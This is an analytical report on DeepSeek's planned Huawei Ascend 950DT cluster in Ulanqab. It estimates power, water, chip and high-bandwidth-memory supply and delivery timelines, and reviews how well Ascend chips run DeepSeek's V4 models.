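The Huxiu columnist doubts that this fully explains Ulanqab's rise. The city was just as cold and cheap in 2013, when Huawei became the first company to sign up, but for the next ten years its data centers mainly stored and backed up data. The columnist credits an exception in the national power system. State Grid, a central government company, runs the grid in eastern Inner Mongolia, but the regional government owns the grid company in the west, which includes Ulanqab. A wind farm there can supply a data center over a private line for as little as 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour,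 compared with about 0.35 yuan from the public grid. That would save a one-gigawatt site running at 80 percent load nearly 500 million yuan a year. The grid company loses the transmission fees, but the regional government gains the investment.

Three western cities won 37 of Inner Mongolia's 42 new AI computing projects in the first half of 2026. The east won almost none, although the eastern city of Chifeng is also cold and windy, and is closer to Beijing. This pattern supports the columnist's theory but doesn't prove it, because the state program's official cluster for the region is also in the west. Demand explains the timing better than either the theory or the state program does. Caixin Global reported that Alibaba opened its first data center project in Ulanqab in 2020 and ran out of room there only after demand jumped in late 2023. Planners had already prepared the city, but companies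 came in large numbers once they needed the power for AI.

### How much electricity the cluster would use

A cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs uses about 100 kilowatts, according to Huawei. That includes the cabinet's ordinary processors, memory and storage, and comes to about 1.56 kilowatts per chip. DeepSeek's order would fill 2,500 cabinets. Huawei's design adds one cabinet of communications equipment for every four cabinets of chips. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a communications cabinet draws half as much power as a chip cabinet.

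| Part of the cluster | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 2,500 chip cabinets | 250 |
| 625 communications cabinets (assumed 50 kilowatts each) | 31 |
| Cooling and other overheads, at a PUE of 1.08 to 1.2 | 23 to 56 |
| Total | 304 to 337 |

Huawei's figure is for the 32-core version of the chip. The faster 36-core version would probably need more power, but chips rarely run at full power all the time.

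Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a nearby campus that can be used to check the estimate. The data center company VNET runs it in the city, possibly for ByteDance. Epoch AI estimates that its computers use 221 megawatts and provide as much computing as 123,000 Nvidia H100s. If the chips are Huawei's older 910Cs, as Epoch AI believes, there are about 156,000 of them, at 1.4 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates the power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and calculates the computing from that, without a count of the chips. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the VNET campus is already larger than Huawei's own site at Horinger and provides more computing than DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would.

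The cluster would draw a third of a gigawatt, which is consistent with Bloomberg's sources saying that the order would supply only part of the site's computing. The site's full gigawatt could power about half a million 950DTs.

The site's electricity would cost a little over 3 billion yuan a year if it drew a full gigawatt constantly, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The 160,000 chips would account for about 1 billion yuan of that, which is between 2 and 7 percent of what DeepSeek may pay for the chips. Caixin Global's digest says Ulanqab's low prices would save a one-gigawatt center 5 billion yuan a year. This looks far too high, since electricity elsewhere would have to cost about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour for the saving to be that large. At an eastern price of 0.6 yuan, the saving would be a little over 2 billion yuan.

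Cheap power matters more to users of Huawei's chips than to users of Nvidia's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that Huawei's previous large system needed 2.6 times as much power as its Nvidia rival for the same amount of computing. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology told Zhao and colleagues that China can make up for weaker chips with plentiful green electricity. It can do so if it has enough of those chips.

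### Contracts for more power than the city has

Five companies signed up in late August to build 6.3 gigawatts: VNET plans 2, Zhonglian Yungang 1.5, GLP 1.3, Chindata 1 and Huayi Yunlian 0.5. By the end of that month the city had agreements for 109 projects with more than 7 million server racks. Zhang reported in October that companies had built 720,000 racks and were running 460,000, so they had built about a tenth of the racks in the agreements.

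The energy company Envision opened a campus on August 6 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Envision says the campus can hold a million AI chips and deliver at least 1 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Yet the whole city of Ulaanqab had only 190,000 petaflops running in October, according to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026). Even if the two figures use different number formats, that could hardly explain a fivefold gap, so most of the campus was probably still empty.

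Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). The 2026 figure averages about one gigawatt, which DeepSeek's site at full load would almost double. Chen Zhigang, a city planning official, said the area around the city's high-tech zone has room for about 10 gigawatts more wind and solar power. This could produce over 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which Chen considers enough for future growth. But the five centers from August would use 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. Chen can be right only if companies build much less than they have signed for, run the centers well below capacity, or draw heavily on other power stations.

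Wind and solar plants also produce far less than their rated power on average. The data center company Centrin has 300 megawatts of wind and solar for its Ulanqab base and expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours of their output a year, an average of 97 megawatts. At that rate, DeepSeek would need about a gigawatt of wind and solar plants for the 160,000 chips alone. It would also need another source of power on still nights. Centrin has 45 megawatts of storage and also relies on the public grid, and DeepSeek would presumably do the same.

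The grid connection is therefore the most likely cause of a power-related delay. China has electricity to spare, and Goldman Sachs expects about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, according to an article on Magzter. But a national surplus is of little use to a site without a substation. Zhao and colleagues report that a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build and a substation three to five years. If planning for a new substation began when DeepSeek first advertised jobs in Ulanqab in April 2026, it would be ready in 2029 at the earliest. To open on time, DeepSeek has to use a connection that already exists or that someone else has already started.

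Grid operators also worry about sudden changes in demand. AI servers can change their power use within a millisecond, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that demand at a gigawatt center could swing by 10 megawatts. It is worse when many data centers disconnect at once. In July 2024, a small voltage disturbance in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts within seconds. Regulators who fear a similar event could require DeepSeek to install more batteries or connect the cluster in stages.

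### Water and workers

Ulanqab is short of water. It has 484 cubic meters per person, less than a quarter of the national average, according to Huxiu's *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* (2026), a commentary on the competition between data centers and herders. One county has closed 2,008 wells since 2020 to protect its groundwater.

DeepSeek's water use would depend on how it cools the chips. Alibaba reports using 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour in its air-cooled data centers and 1.8 liters in those that cool by evaporating water. At these rates, the 160,000 chips would need between 0.5 million and 4.4 million cubic meters a year. All the city's data companies together used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025, or 0.33 percent of the city's consumption, according to its water bureau. The bureau says that data centers may not use groundwater for cooling, and that the city produces about 72 million tonnes of reclaimed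 water a year, about 16 times the higher estimate. Outsiders can't easily check the bureau's numbers, because companies rarely publish their water use by location. Still, a shortage is more likely to restrict how DeepSeek cools its chips than to stop the project.

A shortage of electricians and pipefitters could slow construction, because DeepSeek or its landlords would have to compete for them with the projects that already employ nearly 30,000 people in the high-tech zone. Builders can avoid part of this problem by assembling sections of a data center in factories. Caixin Global reports that a center built this way can be ready in Ulanqab in 100 days. A gigawatt campus usually needs only a few hundred staff once it is running.

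### Signs of DeepSeek's own construction

There is little sign that DeepSeek has started to build. Several sources told China Daily in early August that the company was in talks with the Ulanqab authorities, but the two sides had not committed to a data center. DeepSeek was leasing a limited amount of computing from local providers at the time. Xinhua reported in October that computing in the city supports DeepSeek's model training, which is consistent with such leases. People's Daily Online's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026), published on September 1, treated the gigawatt project as already under way with money from the June funding round, but state media had reported no agreement in the three weeks since the China Daily article.

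The first building on the VNET campus was running 15 months after workers began clearing the land in March 2024, and four buildings with a combined 221 megawatts were running after 20 months. Later buildings there are taking about two years. At the first building's pace, DeepSeek would have needed to start clearing land by about September 2026 to have a building of its own running at the end of 2027. Caixin Global puts the usual construction time in China at 6 to 12 months, so a start in early 2027 could still be enough. DeepSeek can also put the first chips in leased halls, which would avoid construction and the wait for a substation.

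### Power or chips

Chip supply limits the cluster more than the site or its power supply does. Huawei may take more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order, while Ulanqab already had 260,000 finished racks idle in October. If each draws as much power as the racks already in use, together they could support nearly 600 megawatts of equipment, well above what the cluster would need. However, many of them may already have tenants, and older halls would need new cooling and wiring for cabinets that use 100 kilowatts each.

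The gap is wider for the full gigawatt, which could power more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026. Power could become a tighter limit than chip supply after 2028 if Huawei's output grows quickly and the companies that signed in August build most of what they promised. DeepSeek would then need another two thirds of a gigawatt while those companies were also trying to connect to the same grid, and any substation it had not ordered by 2025 might not be ready.

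## Whether Huawei can make the chips in time

Huawei will probably need until early 2028 to deliver all 160,000 chips, because it can't get enough of the fast memory that goes into each one. The processors are much less of a problem. Most of the order could still arrive by the end of 2027, when DeepSeek hopes to open the first part of its site.

Bloomberg's sources said in September, according to 快科技, that shortages of high-end memory and other components would limit 950DT output in 2026 to a few hundred thousand chips. DeepSeek's order of 160,000 would take 80 percent of the year's output if Huawei made 200,000 chips, 53 percent if it made 300,000 and 32 percent if it made 500,000. Huawei also has other customers to supply and wants to export a few chips, so it could hardly fill the order from one year's output even if it made 500,000.

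### Processors from SMIC

SMIC prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each 950DT contains two dies of about 400 square millimeters, so DeepSeek's order needs 320,000 working dies.

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects occur at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die in square millimeters. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor has an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies a D of 0.0026. At that defect rate, SMIC would get a yield of 35 percent for the 950DT's dies, but only 18 percent for the 665-square-millimeter dies of the older 910C.

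A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At a yield of 35 percent, 49 of them work, enough for 24 chips. If one chip in five then fails during packaging, DeepSeek's order needs about 8,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, so the order would use about four days of that capacity. Even at a yield of 10 percent, it would use about two weeks.

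The real margin is smaller. The forecast dates from September 2025 and covers all of SMIC's advanced processes, while the 950DT needs the newest one. SMIC also has to make phone processors and AI chips for other companies. But Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty cores in a slower version of the chip, which raises the useful yield.

Export controls make this stage slower and more expensive. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass takes time and can add defects. But SMIC can still buy older machines that are good enough for this work. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions on equipment months late or not at all, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up.

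Huawei previously obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US controls. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. The dies were for the 910B and 910C, so they can't help fill DeepSeek's order for the 950DT.

In April, The Manila Times blamed controls on chipmaking tools for an expected shortage of Ascend 950 chips. That may be right for the 950PR, because it needs no high-bandwidth memory and Huawei can sell enough of them to put more strain on SMIC. For the 950DT, Huawei should run out of high-bandwidth memory long before it runs out of processors.

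### Who makes HiZQ 2.0

Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 and describes it as its own technology. Huawei has not said who makes the memory or where, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The most likely suppliers are CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller Chinese company. Epoch AI assumes that these two supply most of the memory for the 950DT and that smugglers supply the rest.

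To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer grinds memory dies very thin, etches vertical channels through them, fills the channels with copper and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of working, only about 66 percent of the stacks work. A company new to the process therefore discards many working dies along with the bad ones.

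Epoch AI believes that each 950DT has room for four memory stacks. The 96-gigabyte version would use 24-gigabyte stacks, and the 144-gigabyte version would need 36-gigabyte stacks, which are harder to make. DeepSeek's order would require 640,000 stacks for either version, with a total capacity of 15 petabytes for the smaller version or 23 for the larger. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, Huawei would need 800,000 stacks.

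Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take 40 percent of them. They calculated that 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. The 950DT uses four larger stacks. If Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output and loses a fifth of those stacks in packaging, it could make about 300,000 950DT chips, as long as CXMT can make the newer kind of stack in the same numbers.

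CXMT has far more factory space than it uses for high-bandwidth memory, which takes up only about 9 percent of its wafers in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The rest become ordinary memory. To convert more production lines, CXMT needs additional equipment for etching, filling and bonding. Export controls cover some of it, such as advanced bonding machines from the Korean company Hanmi, according to Patel and colleagues. But CXMT could use older bonding machines and still buy the etching equipment from Japan. It also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. The controls have slowed its expansion but are unlikely to stop it.

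### The stockpile and the smugglers

China bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US cut off sales at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the new rule's announcement and the date it took effect. At 16 gigabytes per stack, the stockpile held about 208 petabytes, nine times what DeepSeek's order would need.

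Huawei has already used most of its share of the stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that what remained at the start of 2026, together with memory smuggled in during 2025, was enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs. The stockpiled memory is older, and its stacks are too small and too slow for the 950DT. It can help DeepSeek only indirectly, by letting Huawei offer 910Cs to customers who might otherwise want 950DTs. That help is running out, as Liang (2026) reported in August in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*.

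Smugglers offer newer memory, and *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's account of one route, which exploits a gap in the US rules. The US bans sales of standalone high-bandwidth memory to China, but when the memory is attached to a processor, officials look at how powerful the processor is. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data center and has packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car trunks. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

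A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of recent memory now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the 640,000 stacks for DeepSeek's order would cost about $2.6 billion. The technology site TechRadar noted that The Information's report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. The report therefore shows that smuggling happens, but not how much memory Huawei gets this way.

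Epoch AI estimated that smuggled memory would be enough for 80,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026. It based this on the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling, and assumed that they charged $15 a gigabyte. At the Shenzhen price of more than $100 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only about 10,000 chips. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative, and it may well be too high given how steeply prices rose that year.

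Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. No published account names DeepSeek as one of these customers. If Huawei made the same request for the 950DT, DeepSeek could get its chips sooner, but it would have to take part in smuggling and accept the loss of damaged memory stacks.

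### What the worldwide shortage changes

Huawei can't legally buy Korean memory, so the worldwide shortage affects it indirectly. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on gray-market memory and typically paid several times what buyers outside China paid. The sources also said Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months.

Foreign customers have also reserved much of the memory that smugglers might otherwise obtain. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes agreements between OpenAI and the two Korean manufacturers with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026.

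The shortage may also make CXMT less eager to expand production of high-bandwidth memory. High prices for ordinary memory let it profit from lines it already knows how to run, while a converted line would produce a lot of waste at first. Beijing can push CXMT to expand anyway, since high-bandwidth memory is a national priority. When Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its chip controls in 2025, they asked for this memory, not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

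### Packaging and assembly

To finish a chip, a packaging company mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired piece of silicon, then tests the result. If one connection fails, the company may have to discard the good parts too. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of 910Cs survive this stage. At the same rate, Huawei would have to start packaging 200,000 chips to deliver 160,000 to DeepSeek. Raising the rate to 90 percent would produce 12.5 percent more chips from the same supply of memory.

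Export controls matter least for packaging, which Epoch AI considers one of China's strengths. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign firms for decades.

According to 快科技's account, Bloomberg's sources did not name the "other components" that are in short supply. They could be switches or the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. In 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was making both for Huawei through shell companies. If the US closes that route, SMIC will have to make them instead. Large systems are also difficult to assemble. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with racks of only 72 chips.

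### How many chips Huawei makes

Three estimates for 2025 agree closely. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards, as reported in 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, while Patel and colleagues had predicted 805,000 and Epoch AI estimated 800,000. Jeffrey Kessler of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He may have left out chips with TSMC dies, but his figure was far below what Huawei could sell.

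Published figures for 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.6 million, partly because some are for chips and others for dies. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies already in stock. Each 910C or 950DT uses two dies, so this would be enough for at most 800,000 of them. The plan included 600,000 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million dies and leave enough for only 200,000 other two-die chips. Huawei must have since raised its target, because by April it planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR alone.

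| Estimate for 2026 | Date | Method | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, relayed by IEEE ComSoc | September 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans; counts dies | Up to 800,000 with two dies each |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Model of CXMT's memory output, without smuggling | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's own expected shipments | 1.5 million |
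| Epoch AI | 2026 | Model of every memory source | 1.5 million, including 320,000 of the 950DT |

Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall in 2026, while Epoch AI expected it nearly to double. They disagree less than it seems, because Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 chips with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for large-scale use, and 430,000 made with old or smuggled stock, which they expected to run out by then. Only 240,000 of the chips in that total use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, slightly fewer than Patel and colleagues had expected. The similar figures are weak confirmation, though, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

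The "few hundred thousand" figure from Bloomberg's sources is stronger evidence for Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs, because the sources presumably knew Huawei's plans and did not rely on a model. If Huawei makes 320,000, DeepSeek's order would equal half of the year's 950DT output.

Banks and market researchers mostly forecast market shares, which are a poor guide to production because a Chinese company's share can rise simply because Nvidia sells less. Tom's Hardware reported that TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, with Chinese suppliers taking about half. IDC counted about 4 million AI cards in China in 2025, so growth of 60 percent would bring the market to 6.4 million, of which Chinese suppliers would sell 3.2 million. If Huawei kept its share of roughly half of Chinese suppliers' sales, it would sell about 1.6 million.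 *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) reports that by July TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent. The same calculation then gives 2.5 million for Huawei, far more than the company itself expects to ship.

### What 2027 could bring

Epoch AI has not published a separate count of 950DTs for 2027, but its assumptions allow a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its monthly output of wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes that finishing a chip takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, so chips finished in 2027 use memory wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027.

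If CXMT expands steadily between those dates, it will start about 385,000 wafers for chips finished in 2027, 3.6 times the roughly 106,000 for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the memory to fall from 75 to 70 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, so Huawei would get about 3.4 times as much as in 2026. That would be enough for about 800,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, or 540,000 with 144 gigabytes.

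Better yields would raise these numbers, but the 960DT could lower them considerably. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the Ascend 960 with 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as three of the smaller 950DTs. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a sister chip, the 960PR, in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). If the 960DT does run mostly on smuggled Korean memory, more of CXMT's output will remain for DeepSeek's chips, but the two chips will compete for the same Chinese memory if smugglers can't supply enough.

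### Who else wants the chips

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before DeepSeek released V4 in April, according to Liu in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*. TrendForce cited a report that the orders had raised prices by around 20 percent. After the release, all three approached Huawei about further orders, as did cloud providers and companies that rent out accelerators.

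These customers mostly wanted the 950PR, the chip then available. Huawei planned to begin mass production in April and ship at full scale in the second half of the year. The 750,000 chips it planned take no high-bandwidth memory away from DeepSeek. But they use the same processor dies as the 950DT, so they would leave fewer chips for DeepSeek if SMIC or the packaging companies fell behind.

But companies that buy the 950PR are likely to want the 950DT next, because Huawei designed the two chips to work together. Buyers also have fewer alternatives now that shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China have stopped.

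ByteDance is probably DeepSeek's biggest rival for the chips. Reuters' sources said Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier, but ByteDance is also buying 100,000 chips this year from the much smaller company Iluvatar CoreX, twice as many as before. Iluvatar even gave ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance would have little reason to buy from Iluvatar if it could get all the Huawei chips it wanted.

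DeepSeek has some advantages over richer customers because it helps Huawei improve its software and its models attract other buyers to Ascend. TrendForce reported that DeepSeek would be among the first companies to deploy the 950DT. Huawei has good reason to keep DeepSeek supplied, but if it disappoints ByteDance, ByteDance could shift its spending to other Chinese chipmakers.

Exports should matter very little. 李 mentioned talks in Russia and Malaysia, and an unconfirmed report that a South Korean cloud company had ordered 2,000 Ascend 950 chips. Even if all 2,000 were 950DTs, they would be less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

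### Did the 950DT arrive on schedule?

Huawei began delivering the 950DT by the fourth quarter of 2026, as it had promised, and a few systems arrived early. In September, Huawei and a branch of the state-owned company China Telecom opened a cluster in Shanghai that can hold up to 1,024 of the chips. Another cluster began operating in mid-November in the southern port city of Shantou, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). ServerNews calls Shantou the first 950DT cluster, but it seems to be the first only for foreign customers, who send requests to China and receive the model's answers.

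Huawei also put its Ascend 950 SuperPoD on sale in September (智东西, *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解*, 2026). Wang Tao, the company's rotating chairman, said the systems were already in large-scale commercial use (钛媒体, *华为汪涛：昇腾超节点部署超过1000套，昇腾950超节点已规模商用*, 2026). Huawei's cloud division began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, as planned (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026).

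The number of 950DTs Huawei has shipped is unknown. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most about 4,000 chips at the reported price. Adding a full cluster in Shanghai brings the total at named sites to about 5,000, compared with the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects for the year. Chinese companies seldom disclose such purchases, so the true number could be much higher. But the chip's on-time launch is weak evidence of large deliveries, since Huawei needed only a few thousand chips for these sites. As of early December, there were no reports that DeepSeek had received any of its order.

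### When DeepSeek's order could be complete

The delivery date depends mainly on how many 950DTs Huawei makes in a year and what share DeepSeek gets. The table assumes that regular deliveries start in January 2027 and continue at a steady rate.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DTs made a year | 800,000 | 540,000 | 320,000 |
| DeepSeek's share | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Chips delivered to DeepSeek a month | 16,700 | 11,250 | 5,300 |
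| Delivered by the end of 2027 | 160,000 | 135,000 | 64,000 |
| Order complete | October 2027 | March 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The early date requires CXMT to expand as SemiAnalysis expects and Huawei to put nearly all its Chinese memory into 96-gigabyte 950DTs. The middle date allows for Huawei to make the 144-gigabyte version instead, or to use a third of the memory in other chips. The late date would follow if Huawei's memory supply stayed at its 2026 level, perhaps because CXMT had poor yields or faced tighter controls on its equipment.

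A 25 percent share is generous, since it is what DeepSeek would get if Huawei divided its output equally among DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent and sold to no one else. At 15 percent, the order would take until April 2028 to fill even in the early case. DeepSeek could get its chips sooner if Huawei sets aside many of those it makes in 2026. But Bloomberg's sources expected the order to take more than a year, which makes a large early delivery unlikely and fits the middle case best.

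The middle case would not delay the opening of the site. DeepSeek would have more than four fifths of its chips by the end of 2027, and it can start serving users with the first few thousand. It would still need time to install and test each delivery. Because of the five-month lag, CXMT would have to start making memory by about July 2027 for chips due at the end of that year.

If the chips are late, DeepSeek might prefer to replace the rest of its order with 960DTs, but it would still face the memory shortage. Half as many 960DTs would match the arithmetic speed of the whole order, but each needs twice as much memory as the largest 950DT, so the total would still be 23 petabytes.

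## How well Ascend chips run DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek already serves its model V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950DT chips. By its own figures, each chip brings in a little over a third as much revenue as a competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200. At that ratio, the 160,000 chips planned for Ulanqab would be equivalent to about 59,000 B200s. DeepSeek used one of its smaller models and software it had tuned itself, so the chips may perform worse with other models or for other companies.

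### What a request demands of the hardware

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its experts. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 98 billion operations in Pro and 26 billion in Flash, plus the operations that relate it to earlier tokens.

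Arithmetic speed limits prefill, the stage when the chips process the prompt. The top version of the 950DT, running at its FP8 peak, could process at most about 10,500 tokens a second with Pro, or 40,000 with Flash.

Decode, the stage when the model writes its answer, depends more on how much data the chips read from memory. That data includes the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores a record of each conversation. *RoofLang* (2026), a paper on simulating inference systems, calculates the amounts for V4-Pro on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. With conversations of about 64,000 tokens, the chips read 85 megabytes for each token they write, 70 percent of it from the KV cache. The parameters add little because up to 32,768 users share each read. With conversations of a million tokens, only 2,048 users fit, and the chips read more than a gigabyte per token. If a 950DT read the same amounts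 per token, its memory could support about 47,000 tokens a second with the shorter conversations but only 3,700 with the longer ones.

A chip's output can be no higher than the lowest of three ceilings, set by its arithmetic, its memory and its links to other chips. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, uses a formula of the same form for a single chip, where the third ceiling comes from the links between the chip's own parts. For a group of chips, the formula becomes:

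tokens per second = min(arithmetic ceiling, memory ceiling, link ceiling)

For V4-Pro with the shorter conversations, the 950DT would reach its arithmetic limit, 10,500 tokens a second, well before its memory limit. But *RoofLang*'s 32,768 users come to 512 per chip, so each would get only about 20 tokens a second. To answer faster, DeepSeek would have to serve fewer users at once, which would make memory the limit again.

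### Why the experts need fast links

Using only a few experts per token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. DeepSeek stores most of them in FP4, which brings V4-Pro down to about 850 gigabytes by *RoofLang*'s figures, roughly half of what it would need at one byte per parameter. A copy would just fit on six 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each or nine with 96, with almost no room left for users' conversations.

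DeepSeek therefore spreads the experts over many more chips. Each chip holds a few experts and processes tokens from users across the whole group. In every layer, a chip sends each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle until the data arrives.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to hide this delay. The software divides the experts into waves. While the chips compute one wave, they send out the data for the next and return the results of the one before. The links cause no delay as long as

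C / B ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes sent per token,

where C is a chip's arithmetic speed and B is the speed of its links. For V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte, so one gigabyte a second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 teraFLOPS of arithmetic.

A 950DT can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to support 6,100 teraFLOPS of computation, or six times its FP8 peak. In practice the margin is smaller, because distant chips share links. Outside a 72-chip rack, Nvidia's links run at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to support about 600 teraFLOPS. Huawei's large linked systems therefore suit models like DeepSeek's well, even though their chips are slower than Nvidia's.

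DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It reported speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over good software without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times for work that needs quick answers. At first it published only the Nvidia version.

### Getting V4 to run on Ascend

Chipmakers normally receive a new model before its release so they can tune their software for it. DeepSeek gave Huawei a head start of several weeks with V4 but had not given Nvidia or AMD the same chance, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, which cites Reuters. Reuters also reported that Cambricon was the second Chinese chip designer that helped rewrite parts of V4's code, and that DeepSeek was working on two more variants of the model for Chinese chips.

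On release day, Huawei said its whole line of linked Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, according to the South China Morning Post. That meant V4 would run on them, but gave little indication of how fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined the release-day software for the 950DT and described how Huawei, too, overlapped computing with communication.

The hard part of such a move is the software between the model and the chip. A chip runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA has fast, well-tested kernels built up over many years. On Ascend, CANN supplies the kernels, the compiler and the communication software. If CANN lacks a fast kernel for some operation, the model runs slowly or crashes until someone writes one. This is more likely with V4 because it relates tokens to one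 another in an unusual way.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), from a university in Shenzhen, describes running two models on 16 older Ascend 910 chips: V4-Flash and a version of it that also reads images. Yu used Huawei's add-on to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and needed twelve patches to the add-on to get both models working. One bug silently corrupted the model's output, and under heavy use the chips sometimes failed and the service had to restart. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed. In the end, the image version scored at least as well on two benchmarks as it had on its original software, so the chips could run it correctly.

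Yu's experience is a warning to ordinary users, but a poor guide to how well the chips will work at Ulanqab. Yu used one machine with an older chip, and several of the bugs appeared only because the image version needed an unusual setup. DeepSeek also writes its own kernels and has help from Huawei's engineers.

### The tools of September 30

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released a set of programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's support. The most important is TileLang, a language in which programmers describe a kernel at a higher level and leave the chip-specific details to a compiler. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), DeepSeek said TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA. DeepSeek had already used TileLang on Nvidia chips for most of the kernels in V4's training.

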